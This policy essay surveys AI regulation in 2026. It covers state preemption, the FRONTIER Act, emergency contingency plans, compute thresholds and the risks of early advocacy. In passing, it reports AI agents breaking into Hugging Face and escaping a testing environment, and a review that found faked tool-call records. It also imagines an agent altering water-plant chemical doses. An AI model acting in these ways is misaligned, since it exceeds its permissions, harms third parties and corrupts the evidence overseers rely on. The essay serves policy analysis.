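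Trump then tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that would treat some state AI laws as already preempted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

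The group is probably right about the law, but pressure can sway states even without a court ruling. Utah dropped its bill after the White House letter. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one that relies mainly on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. In December, Fiefia said of such a freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

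The July bill narrowed preemption to new duties on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the preemption is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The bill would therefore have copied the state laws and then put their subject under federal control. That could still be a good trade for supporters of those laws, since most states have no such law and the federal penalties are higher. But Congress rarely updates its laws quickly, and California would have lost the power to add new duties if the federal ones proved too weak.

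On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. Ten days later, she had not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Politico* reported that the new version also expands incident reporting and adds disclosures and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

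The industry complains that 50 sets of rules cost too much, especially for small businesses. That complaint is reasonable in general, since the CCIA, a trade group, counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It applies less to this bill, because hardly any small business can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The stronger objection to a floor is that someone has to decide which laws are "more protective", and two states could each pass a stricter rule that conflicts with the other's.

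Removing broad preemption makes the bill more attractive to states but less attractive to the companies and Republicans who supported it mainly to get a single standard. The choice of whether to preempt state law also held up the oil spill bill for years.

### The second test in 2026

Washington began to pay more attention to advanced AI before the year's most famous incident. In early June Trump signed an executive order on AI security, which IAPP describes as a turn towards oversight of the most powerful models, at least where they affect national security. A successor could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

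In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The discussion draft was already seven weeks old, so the bill did not originate with the incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the drafters shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The incident may have encouraged this change, but New York's existing 72-hour deadline is an equally good explanation.

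The seven weeks before introduction were a short version of what Kingdon called softening up. Critics objected to the June draft, and the sponsors narrowed it. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI audits, had concerns about the draft but called the July bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", according to Capitol Releases. It was one of dozens of AI bills that members had introduced by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

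On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Four of the six companies had made voluntary promises to Biden in July 2023. The outside auditor is a new element. State and federal bills had already made the idea familiar, though that doesn't prove the drafters took it from them.

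In November the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and a large majority in the House. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but HR NEWS reported that voters did not rank AI among their deciding issues. Many respondents to the exit poll were probably thinking of data centres, since voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. Opposition to data centres is weak evidence that voters want audits of frontier models.

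The main AI-related bill that Congress passed after the election deals with construction permitting. The House approved it on 1 December by 249 votes to 176, after the Senate had passed it. It will speed up approvals for data centres on federal land, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). Supporters also expect it to make data centres pay for the energy they use, according to Associated Press reporting relayed in Denver7's *Some Colorado lawmakers, preservation experts disapprove of recently passed federal permitting bill*. On 3 December the bill was waiting for Trump's signature, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026).

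Congress still had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, and the annual defence bill was its best remaining chance to act on AI in 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each approved a version by mid-October. In November, a scandal drew attention to Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and to a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. Members of both parties tried to add export controls to the bill, and Lau and colleagues report that the House leaders of both parties supported doing so.

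They drew the proposed text from four existing bills, including the Chip Security Act, which had been in Congress since May 2025. Members were still circulating revised wording on 1 December, so the outcome was uncertain. But a scandal, several finished drafts and a bill that Congress passes every year were about as favourable a combination as people who prepare proposals can expect. As in 2023, the national-security coalition was better placed to use it than the safety groups.

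### Readiness, speed and legal force compared with 2023

In January 2023 the safety proposals were ideas and options memos. By July 2026 Congress had a bill that named a responsible official and set penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and a similar law had been in force in California for half a year. The bill still lacked some of the later stages of readiness. The June draft proposed money for a testing body, but the July summary mentions no general budget, and the bill's registration fees would pay only for the register. Nobody had licensed an assessor or rehearsed the reporting system.

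The first responses also came faster in 2026 than in 2023. Biden signed his order 11 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sponsors of the 2026 bill introduced it within two weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, and the White House reached its accord about ten weeks after the attack.

The legal force of the federal response did not improve in the same way. Biden's order imposed reporting duties, while the 2026 accord relies on promises. The states and the EU made the binding progress. Drafting was probably not the main obstacle in 2023. If it had been, Congress should have found it much easier to legislate in 2026, but the sponsors were still negotiating over preemption, and Trump had opposed even a Republican's state bill.

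December 2026 is too early to call the second attempt a failure, though. The oil spill law took 17 months to pass after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, even though a bill was already in Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse, but Trahan can reintroduce hers with much the same text. In the next Congress, the bill would need at least four Republican votes to get past a filibuster, even with 56 Democratic senators.

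## Contingency plans for an AI emergency

Washington's response to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 took months. If an AI system were still causing damage, officials might have only hours to act. A contingency plan sets out in advance who does what once a stated condition is met.

A bill's supporters can use a disaster to win votes for it, but a contingency plan must be approved beforehand because the people carrying it out won't have time to persuade anyone. A plan also can't create legal powers, so if it relies on a new one, Congress has to pass a bill first. The table splits a plan into seven parts and fills them in with an invented American example.

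| Part | Question it answers | Invented plan |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as an emergency? | An AI system has caused, or is about to cause, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Trigger | What lets someone act? | The federal AI testing centre (CAISI) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA) both confirm that the definition is met |
| Decision-maker | Who starts the plan? | The secretary of homeland security |
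| Legal power | Which law allows it? | A power to order shutdowns, if Congress grants one |
| Information source | Who supplies the facts? | The developer, which must report incidents within 72 hours |
| First actions | What happens first? | The developer suspends the model |
| End condition | When does it stop? | The developer has found and fixed the cause |

The definition of an emergency is easy to confuse with the trigger for acting on it. The trigger has to be something officials can observe, such as a test result or a report.

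### Treaties to sign after a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present. The United States can regulate its own companies and sees no reason to bind them by treaty. China will not let outside inspectors see confidential model weights. Smaller powers want investment and access to the technology more than strict rules. Governments also disagree about basic facts. The authors think rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes doing nothing unacceptable.

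They therefore want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" treaties now. Countries would settle the main obligations and wording in advance, and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until they bring a treaty into force. The text would be modular, so negotiators could use the parts that fit the crisis. Countries would also agree on red lines for unacceptable risks, and crossing one would trigger a set response. AI safety institutes would get a formal role in emergencies and funding for it. At home, governments would have emergency powers with defined triggers, subject to limits set by the courts.

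The paper's best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, officials understood how the losses spread, and central banks already had the powers and staff to respond. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board from an older forum and agreed on the Basel III rules for bank capital. This is good evidence for building institutions early, but weaker evidence for drafting treaties, because Basel III is a set of standards rather than a treaty. Regulators agreed on the standards, and each country put them into its own law.

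The WannaCry attack of May 2017 supports the argument less. The malicious program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded a ransom. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it that evening by registering an internet address. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the attack produced "minimal international governance". They also credit it with helping to clarify which targets are off limits to states, although in a footnote they date the UN's norms on the subject to 2015, two years before the attack.

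Their third case, COVID-19, killed millions of people but produced few lasting international arrangements. Only one of the three crises led to strong international rules. The authors attribute the difference to four conditions: harm that falls evenly on the major powers, existing institutions, agreement about the facts, and concentrated authority. Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matter. An AI disaster would probably fail to meet at least two of them. If an American company's model caused it, China would have someone to blame, and the authors say that countries are losing the ability to agree on facts.

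Two examples that the paper mentions only briefly are more useful. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted conventions on early warning and mutual assistance within five months. Negotiators could work from guidelines on both subjects that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985. In 2016, countries adopted a limit on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years after a draft was ready and without a sudden disaster to prompt them. Both examples support drafting early, but the second suggests that agreement doesn't have to wait for a crisis.

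### What officials did in RAND's exercises

In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested how governments might cope with an AI emergency. They ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals carried out large-scale cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the government had publicly backed and funded. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards.

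Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They could not reliably test FlowGPT themselves, so they had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Nobody had assessed how exposed the country's essential services were, so participants could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations were too slow to help. In the second round, participants lost most of their remaining leverage because nobody can recall an open model.

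At most 60 people took part, and the designers chose a scenario in which the government had a conflict of interest. Shamir and colleagues did not compare these groups with others that had an agreed threshold, so we can't tell from the exercises how much a threshold would have helped. But participants argued over what counted as a crisis in all three countries, which suggests that the problem was not specific to one group.

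### American powers and China's four phases

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends two kinds of document. Incident-response playbooks tell agencies how to contain a particular attack or failure. Policy playbooks list the powers officials could use to change the rules quickly, and the people they must inform. The report also recommends regular exercises that include AI companies, because plans otherwise go out of date. The US government's national plan for cyber incidents, for example, went eight years without a substantive revision.

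They list several powers that already exist, each with limits.

| Existing power | What it allows | Limit in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | The president can activate more than 130 dormant powers | Adds no power of its own |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Control of international transactions | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act | Broad power over domestic industry | Its main provisions had expired when the report came out |
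| CISA emergency directives | Orders that civilian agencies must follow within hours or days | Don't bind most private companies |
| "Good cause" rulemaking | An agency can skip public comment | The agency must already have authority over the subject |

None of these clearly lets an official order an American company to suspend its model after an accident in the United States. In September 2026 President Trump argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. He has a point about particular industries, where some regulators have emergency powers that apply whatever caused the danger. But prosecuting a company afterwards does not stop a model that is causing harm now. His June 2026 order lets developers give the government access to powerful models up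 to 30 days before release, but Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that this is voluntary and that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

China's planning for AI emergencies builds on its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally help the affected area recover and rebuild. In February 2025 a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

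In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) say that current Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to make frontier developers test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. These policies would fit the first two phases. They compare the policies to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

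Using test results as the trigger has an advantage, because people can usually agree on a test result more easily than on the cause of a disaster. The government would still need a plan for a model that passes its tests and causes a disaster anyway.

### Shutdown orders and the House caucus

Two pending bills would supply some of the missing legal power. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would apply only if a catastrophic risk were imminent. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the bill and wanted a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

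The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The government could also restrict a model (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), which would be a useful smaller step.

A trigger based on capability lets officials act before anyone gets hurt, but it might also cover a model that is working normally, such as the one OpenAI rated critically dangerous in September. A trigger based on imminent risk is narrower, though officials would have to show that harm was imminent, perhaps while the developer denied it.

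The bipartisan House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus promises to quickly bring developers, experts and officials together after a serious incident to brief members and identify possible policies (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026). Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). A caucus cannot issue subpoenas or give companies orders, so while its briefings may help Congress use a policy window, someone else has to deal with the emergency.

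### When nobody agrees that AI is the cause

OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to a letter from ten members of Congress reported in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death, but such deadlines don't help much when a company hasn't noticed the incident.

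The records may also be wrong. An outside review of the break-in came out on 26 August, about six weeks later. MeriTalk reports that the reviewers found faked tool calls (an agent's requests to run a program or use an outside service) in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, and described the faking as small-scale. Still, a plan that relies only on the developer's logs could depend on evidence that the AI system has altered.

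Even ordinary cyberattacks can be hard to explain. After Chinese hackers broke into American government email accounts in 2023, Microsoft published an incorrect explanation of the cause. The federal board that investigated did not report until April 2024. Egan and colleagues warn that after some incidents it may be unclear whether AI was involved, and propose a full-time review board with power to demand evidence. Such a board would help the government learn from an incident, but its findings would probably come too late to help decide whether to start an emergency plan.

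The people who know the most also often have reasons to disagree about the cause. A developer can blame how its customer set up the model, while the customer blames the model itself. A government that has promoted the model may prefer to blame foreign hackers, who will sometimes be responsible.

### An invented incident at eleven water plants

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent that controls chemical dosing at water plants. The agent runs on another company's frontier model. One Monday, operators at 11 plants in four states find that the doses changed overnight, and they switch to manual control. Nobody is ill. The cause could be a stolen password, a faulty software update, or the agent trying to cut chemical costs.

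The invented plan stalls because no one can establish whether its trigger has been met. Nobody has died and the damage is a few million dollars, so the plan applies only if the agent is "about to cause" something much worse. CISA suspects a stolen password. CAISI cannot judge without the logs, which belong to a software company worried about lawsuits. The model's developer believes this is a customer's problem, so it thinks it has nothing to report.

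The legal power is also a poor fit. Even if Congress has passed a shutdown law, lawyers may disagree about whether the danger comes from the model or the product built on it. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue emergency orders to protect drinking water when local authorities have not acted, but the plan doesn't mention the agency. Writing the kind of policy playbook CNAS recommends should have revealed this omission.

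The secretary's only prepared action is to suspend the whole model, which would also cut off hospitals and thousands of businesses. She needs a smaller option, for reasons we can illustrate with a rough calculation, again using invented numbers. Switching off the water agents for three days costs $2 million and prevents $100 million in expected harm if they are responsible, so it is worth doing if the chance that they are responsible is more than 2 per cent. Suspending the model everywhere costs $600 million and prevents $1 billion in expected harm if the model itself is at fault, so she would need to be more than 60 per cent sure. If she puts each chance at 20 per cent on Monday, she should switch off the water agents and leave the model running, but the plan requires proof before she can switch off either.

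A better plan would have a lower trigger for small, reversible steps. An unexplained failure at several sites using the same AI product could be enough for officials to preserve the logs, disconnect that product for 72 hours and bring in independent testers, even before they agree on the cause. They would need much stronger evidence to suspend the model.

A low threshold for emergency orders will cause false alarms, and companies may stop cooperating after a few of them. A president could also abuse a low threshold to punish a company he disliked. An order should therefore expire after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. This is also safer than keeping the order in place until the developer finds the cause, which could take weeks.

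## Costs and risks of promoting AI safety proposals early

Officials can set a contingency plan aside until they need it, but a bill needs supporters, so its proponents usually have to argue for it in public before they can be sure it is right. They may end up defending an outdated rule if the technology changes, or lose credibility if the harm they predict is slow to arrive. An early campaign also gives opponents time to organise, and it can encourage a hurried law that leaves the problem unsolved.

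### How compute thresholds go out of date

The threshold of 10^26 operations began as a stopgap in President Biden's 2023 executive order and has become the default in American AI laws and bills, so it matters whether it was a good choice.

The case for compute thresholds is that regulators need a quick way to decide which models to examine. Besides the advantages Anderljung and colleagues listed in 2023, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a cloud company can check training compute without seeing trade secrets, and that compute roughly tracks what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) adds that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not seen in existing ones. A test for known dangers could miss those abilities.

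Heim and Koessler want governments to use a training compute threshold as a first filter to identify which developers must report and run tests. The test results, not the threshold, would then determine which safeguards a model needs.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that no government had justified a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other number, and that the link between computation and risk keeps changing. She cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small model trained on a lot of data can use as much computation as a large one trained on less. But better data and training methods let developers get the same abilities from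 less computation, as Heim and Koessler accept.

Developers can also use the computation later, when someone uses the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that ten times as much computation to answer a question helps about as much as five times as much (10^0.7) in training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual computation performs like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10^27, operations. Its training computation still falls below both the European and American thresholds.

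Ord notes that many techniques stop improving well before that point, and that the extra computation helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics. Counting this computation towards the threshold would be awkward, because the rule would then depend on how people use a model as well as how its developer trained it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's rules, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary code all left out the computation used to run a model.

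Small models can gain a lot this way. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that let a model with 4 billion parameters match larger ones such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. The protein model ESM3 used about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, though *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk. Biden's order would probably have covered ESM3, because it set a separate threshold of 10^23 for biological models.

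A fixed compute threshold also covers more ordinary models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that about 30 public models had passed 10^25 operations by April 2025 and two had passed 10^26. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. Such a threshold can cover harmless large models while missing a dangerous small one.

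Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold for "systemic" AI models "when necessary" to keep up with the technology (ai-act-law.eu). Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to help their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

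An outdated threshold matters more when it triggers stricter requirements. Mistakenly including a harmless model does little harm if the company only has to send the government a report, but could delay a useful product for months if the company needs a licence. Advocates of strict limits therefore have the most to lose from choosing a number early, and they don't agree on one. Four treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

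### The pause letter and false alarms

A reasonable warning can seem foolish if no disaster soon follows. Suppose someone estimates that an AI disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year. Even if the estimate is right, there is a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) that no disaster will happen within three years. If none does, many listeners will decide that the warning was false.

An early warning about AI can make people take later warnings less seriously if the harm doesn't appear. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and critics still cite the episode as a false alarm. Tornado warnings provide better evidence of this risk. In a 2009 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more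 people in parts of the United States where more of the earlier warnings had been false. Warnings about AI are harder for people to check than tornado warnings, which they can compare with the weather outside.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the March 2023 pause letter, including Bengio and Elon Musk, though some early signatures were fake. The letter drew criticism from several directions. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose research the letter cited, replied that it distracted people from harm that companies were already causing. Yann LeCun of Meta and Andrew Ng, both prominent AI researchers, thought the danger was remote and a pause would hold back useful work. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, thought it asked for far too little.

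Only LeCun and Ng objected mainly that the warning was premature. The letter did not predict a disaster by any particular date, though its demand for an immediate six-month pause implied that one might be close. It didn't noticeably reduce its supporters' influence that year. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and by November governments were meeting at Bletchley. ChatGPT might have led to both without the letter, but the letter clearly had not made the subject too embarrassing to discuss.

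The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which many people in 2023 would have called science fiction, makes the general worry of the 2023 letter's signatories look more reasonable. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had not signed the letter, was saying that the industry must slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that he wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety.

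The incident is much weaker support for the pause itself, because six months without training would have ended in the autumn of 2023, nearly three years before the break-in. LeCun and Ng could point out that the attack killed nobody and that people had three years of useful products before it. Advocates who want to be believed after a quiet period would do better to publish a probability and a condition for acting, such as a test result, than to imply a date.

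### Opposition and partisanship

Early advocacy gives opponents something specific to organize against. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. After the fight over California's SB 1047, AI investors and executives funded a network of super PACs. Two of its donors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had cited AI policy as one of their reasons for supporting Trump in 2024.

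Ordinary voters show little sign of dividing by party on AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. In a Gallup survey the same year, about 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. These answers don't show how much either group would give up for such rules, but the parties are much closer here than they are on climate change.

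Politicians' votes also suggest some agreement between the parties. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a freeze on state AI laws exaggerates that agreement, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the freeze, voted to remove it once he was going to lose. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, but in 2026 Republicans disagreed with one another as well as with Democrats. Republicans in Utah and in the White House, for example, disagreed over a state AI safety bill.

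Some of the partisanship would have developed anyway. Trump revoked the AI order in a document that cancelled 78 of Biden's executive actions, so the repeal is weak evidence of a particular backlash against AI safety. In its platform, the Republican Party said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", which describes the order's sections on discrimination better than its reporting threshold. Companies also tend to organise against costly rules that look likely to pass, whether or not AI safety groups provoke them. The cryptocurrency industry, for example, built its own super PAC.

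Early advocacy probably did more to hasten this opposition than to create it. Working mainly through a Democratic White House may also have linked the proposals to the Democratic Party. In a study of climate news, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that Republican scepticism tended to rise after coverage of Democratic politicians' messages. In 2023, advocates who wanted quick federal action had to persuade a Democratic president, but they could still have put more work into Republican legislators and states.

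### Hasty laws and faster development

Public warnings about AI can interest people in building it. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI, by getting people interested and helping DeepMind find funding. More recently Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, combined warnings about powerful AI with a proposal for a government project costing trillions of dollars, as Winter and Bullock (2026) recount in *Radical Optionality*. Altman's remark was partly a taunt, though, and ChatGPT's commercial success probably attracted far more money than any warning did.

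Attention can also produce bad laws. The political scientist Moshe Maor defines policy overreaction as policy whose costs, real or perceived, exceed its benefits. Researchers usually identify overreactions afterwards, when they know whether the feared harm occurred, so the concept is more useful for describing mistakes than for preventing them.

A proposal prepared before a crisis can become law during one without much scrutiny, even if the evidence for it is weak. In 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act almost unanimously. The law stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited and required chief executives to certify their accounts. In the best-known study of hasty lawmaking, published in 2005, law professor Roberta Romano argued that most existing research gave little reason to expect the law's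 main corporate governance rules to work. Reformers had promoted several of these rules for years, and Congress adopted them in a panic without much debate.

If Romano is right, preparation made the law worse by giving a frightened legislature a stock of poor ideas. Later evidence is more favorable to the law. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed the research in 2014 and found signs that financial reporting had improved, though they thought nobody could say whether the law's benefits exceeded its costs. Romano's point about the process still stands, because softening up can make a bad proposal as familiar as a good one, and familiarity isn't evidence that a proposal works.

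If a weak law passes during a policy window, legislators may not return to the issue for years. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left tens of thousands of existing chemicals on the market without requiring new tests. In 1991 a court overturned most of a federal asbestos ban issued under the act, and Congress did not substantially strengthen the law until 2016. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, and conclude that Congress would probably not revisit a broad preemption law. Their reasoning also applies to the modest transparency laws they favour, since a modest federal AI law could be the only one for years.

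But a first law sometimes makes the next one easier. Within ten months, a stronger federal bill had drawn much of its text from California's SB 53. This was possible because SB 53 left other governments free to pass stronger laws, whereas a federal law with broad preemption would stop states from doing so.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting would avoid many of these problems, but when the proposal is released, committee staff will not have heard of it, critics will not have found its mistakes, and nobody will have worked out which concessions would win a vote. The US Treasury, for example, did not make its 2007 mortgage subsidy proposal public, and outside groups endorsed a rival plan.

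Rivals can also define the basic terms. The 10^26 threshold remained in use after a repeal and a change of government, largely because it was already in print when other legislators needed a number. That persistence is the main reason to be careful about publishing a number early, but it also means that a group with doubts about 10^26 should have proposed an alternative in 2023.

Some work can't start at the last minute. Winter and Bullock estimate that it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write suitable legal powers. A treaty that limits AI training would need a way to check how other countries are using their chips. Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that barely 50 people worldwide are working on that problem, even by some optimistic counts.

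### Ways to prepare without committing too early

Several strategies try to keep the benefits of early work while avoiding some of its costs.

| Strategy | Cost it reduces most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Radical optionality | Commitment to a rule that ages badly | Needs money and votes before the danger is obvious |
| Low-regret measures | Lost credibility if the harm is late | People disagree about what they would regret |
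| Private drafting, delayed advocacy | Early opposition | No softening up and little outside criticism |
| Rules with review dates | A bad law that lasts | Opponents get another chance to weaken a good one |

Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" means avoiding strict rules for now while spending heavily on the government's ability to regulate later. They call for safety reporting by developers, protection for whistleblowers, more government testing and better pay for technical staff. Agencies would define "frontier model" because they can update a definition faster than Congress. One of their examples is the $100 million cost threshold in SB 1047, which was vetoed. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the example shows how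 quickly a cost threshold can become outdated.

Supporters of early AI safety proposals argue that such measures would hardly burden companies. Under Biden's proposed reporting rule, about five companies would each have sent the government an email every few months, and none of them objected to the basic idea. The rule still disappeared when Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A light burden is therefore not enough to make a measure last if only one party has adopted it.

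A government with more power to regulate may use it badly. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and they leave out wider emergency powers because a president could use them against a company he disliked. Leaving these powers out is sensible, but officials would then have no clear power to order a shutdown in an emergency.

Fist and colleagues, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, apply a stricter test. Each measure should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if the danger never appears. It should also not disadvantage cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. They list 23 measures that they think pass, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing centre.

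A well-funded testing centre would be useful for cybersecurity even if AI progress stopped, so its supporters would have little to regret. Other proposals on the list are more contentious. Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain time and bargaining power. Someone who thinks competition with China is the main danger might deeply regret such a policy.

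Private drafting keeps the details from opponents until a policy window opens. The Treasury had good reason to keep its 2008 bank plan private because publishing it could have caused a panic, but few AI proposals carry that risk. Secrecy would also give critics, who have already seen reports about donor-funded fellows, another reason to be suspicious. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general idea and show the draft to a few legislators from each party and at least one expert likely to dislike it.

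Review dates are useful only if they prompt action. Most of the PATRIOT Act's expiry dates led to little change. Automatic expiry is risky for a safety rule because opponents only have to block its renewal to end it. Fixed starting dates can also be delayed, as they were for the EU's rules on high-risk AI.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better model. It requires regular scientific reviews, and countries can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. They used this procedure several times to speed up the phase-out as evidence of ozone damage grew and substitutes became available.

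An AI law could define its threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But the threshold would rise as companies trained larger models, so a model could drop out of the rules without becoming any less dangerous. A regulator would therefore need the power to keep such a model covered if tests showed it could cause serious harm.
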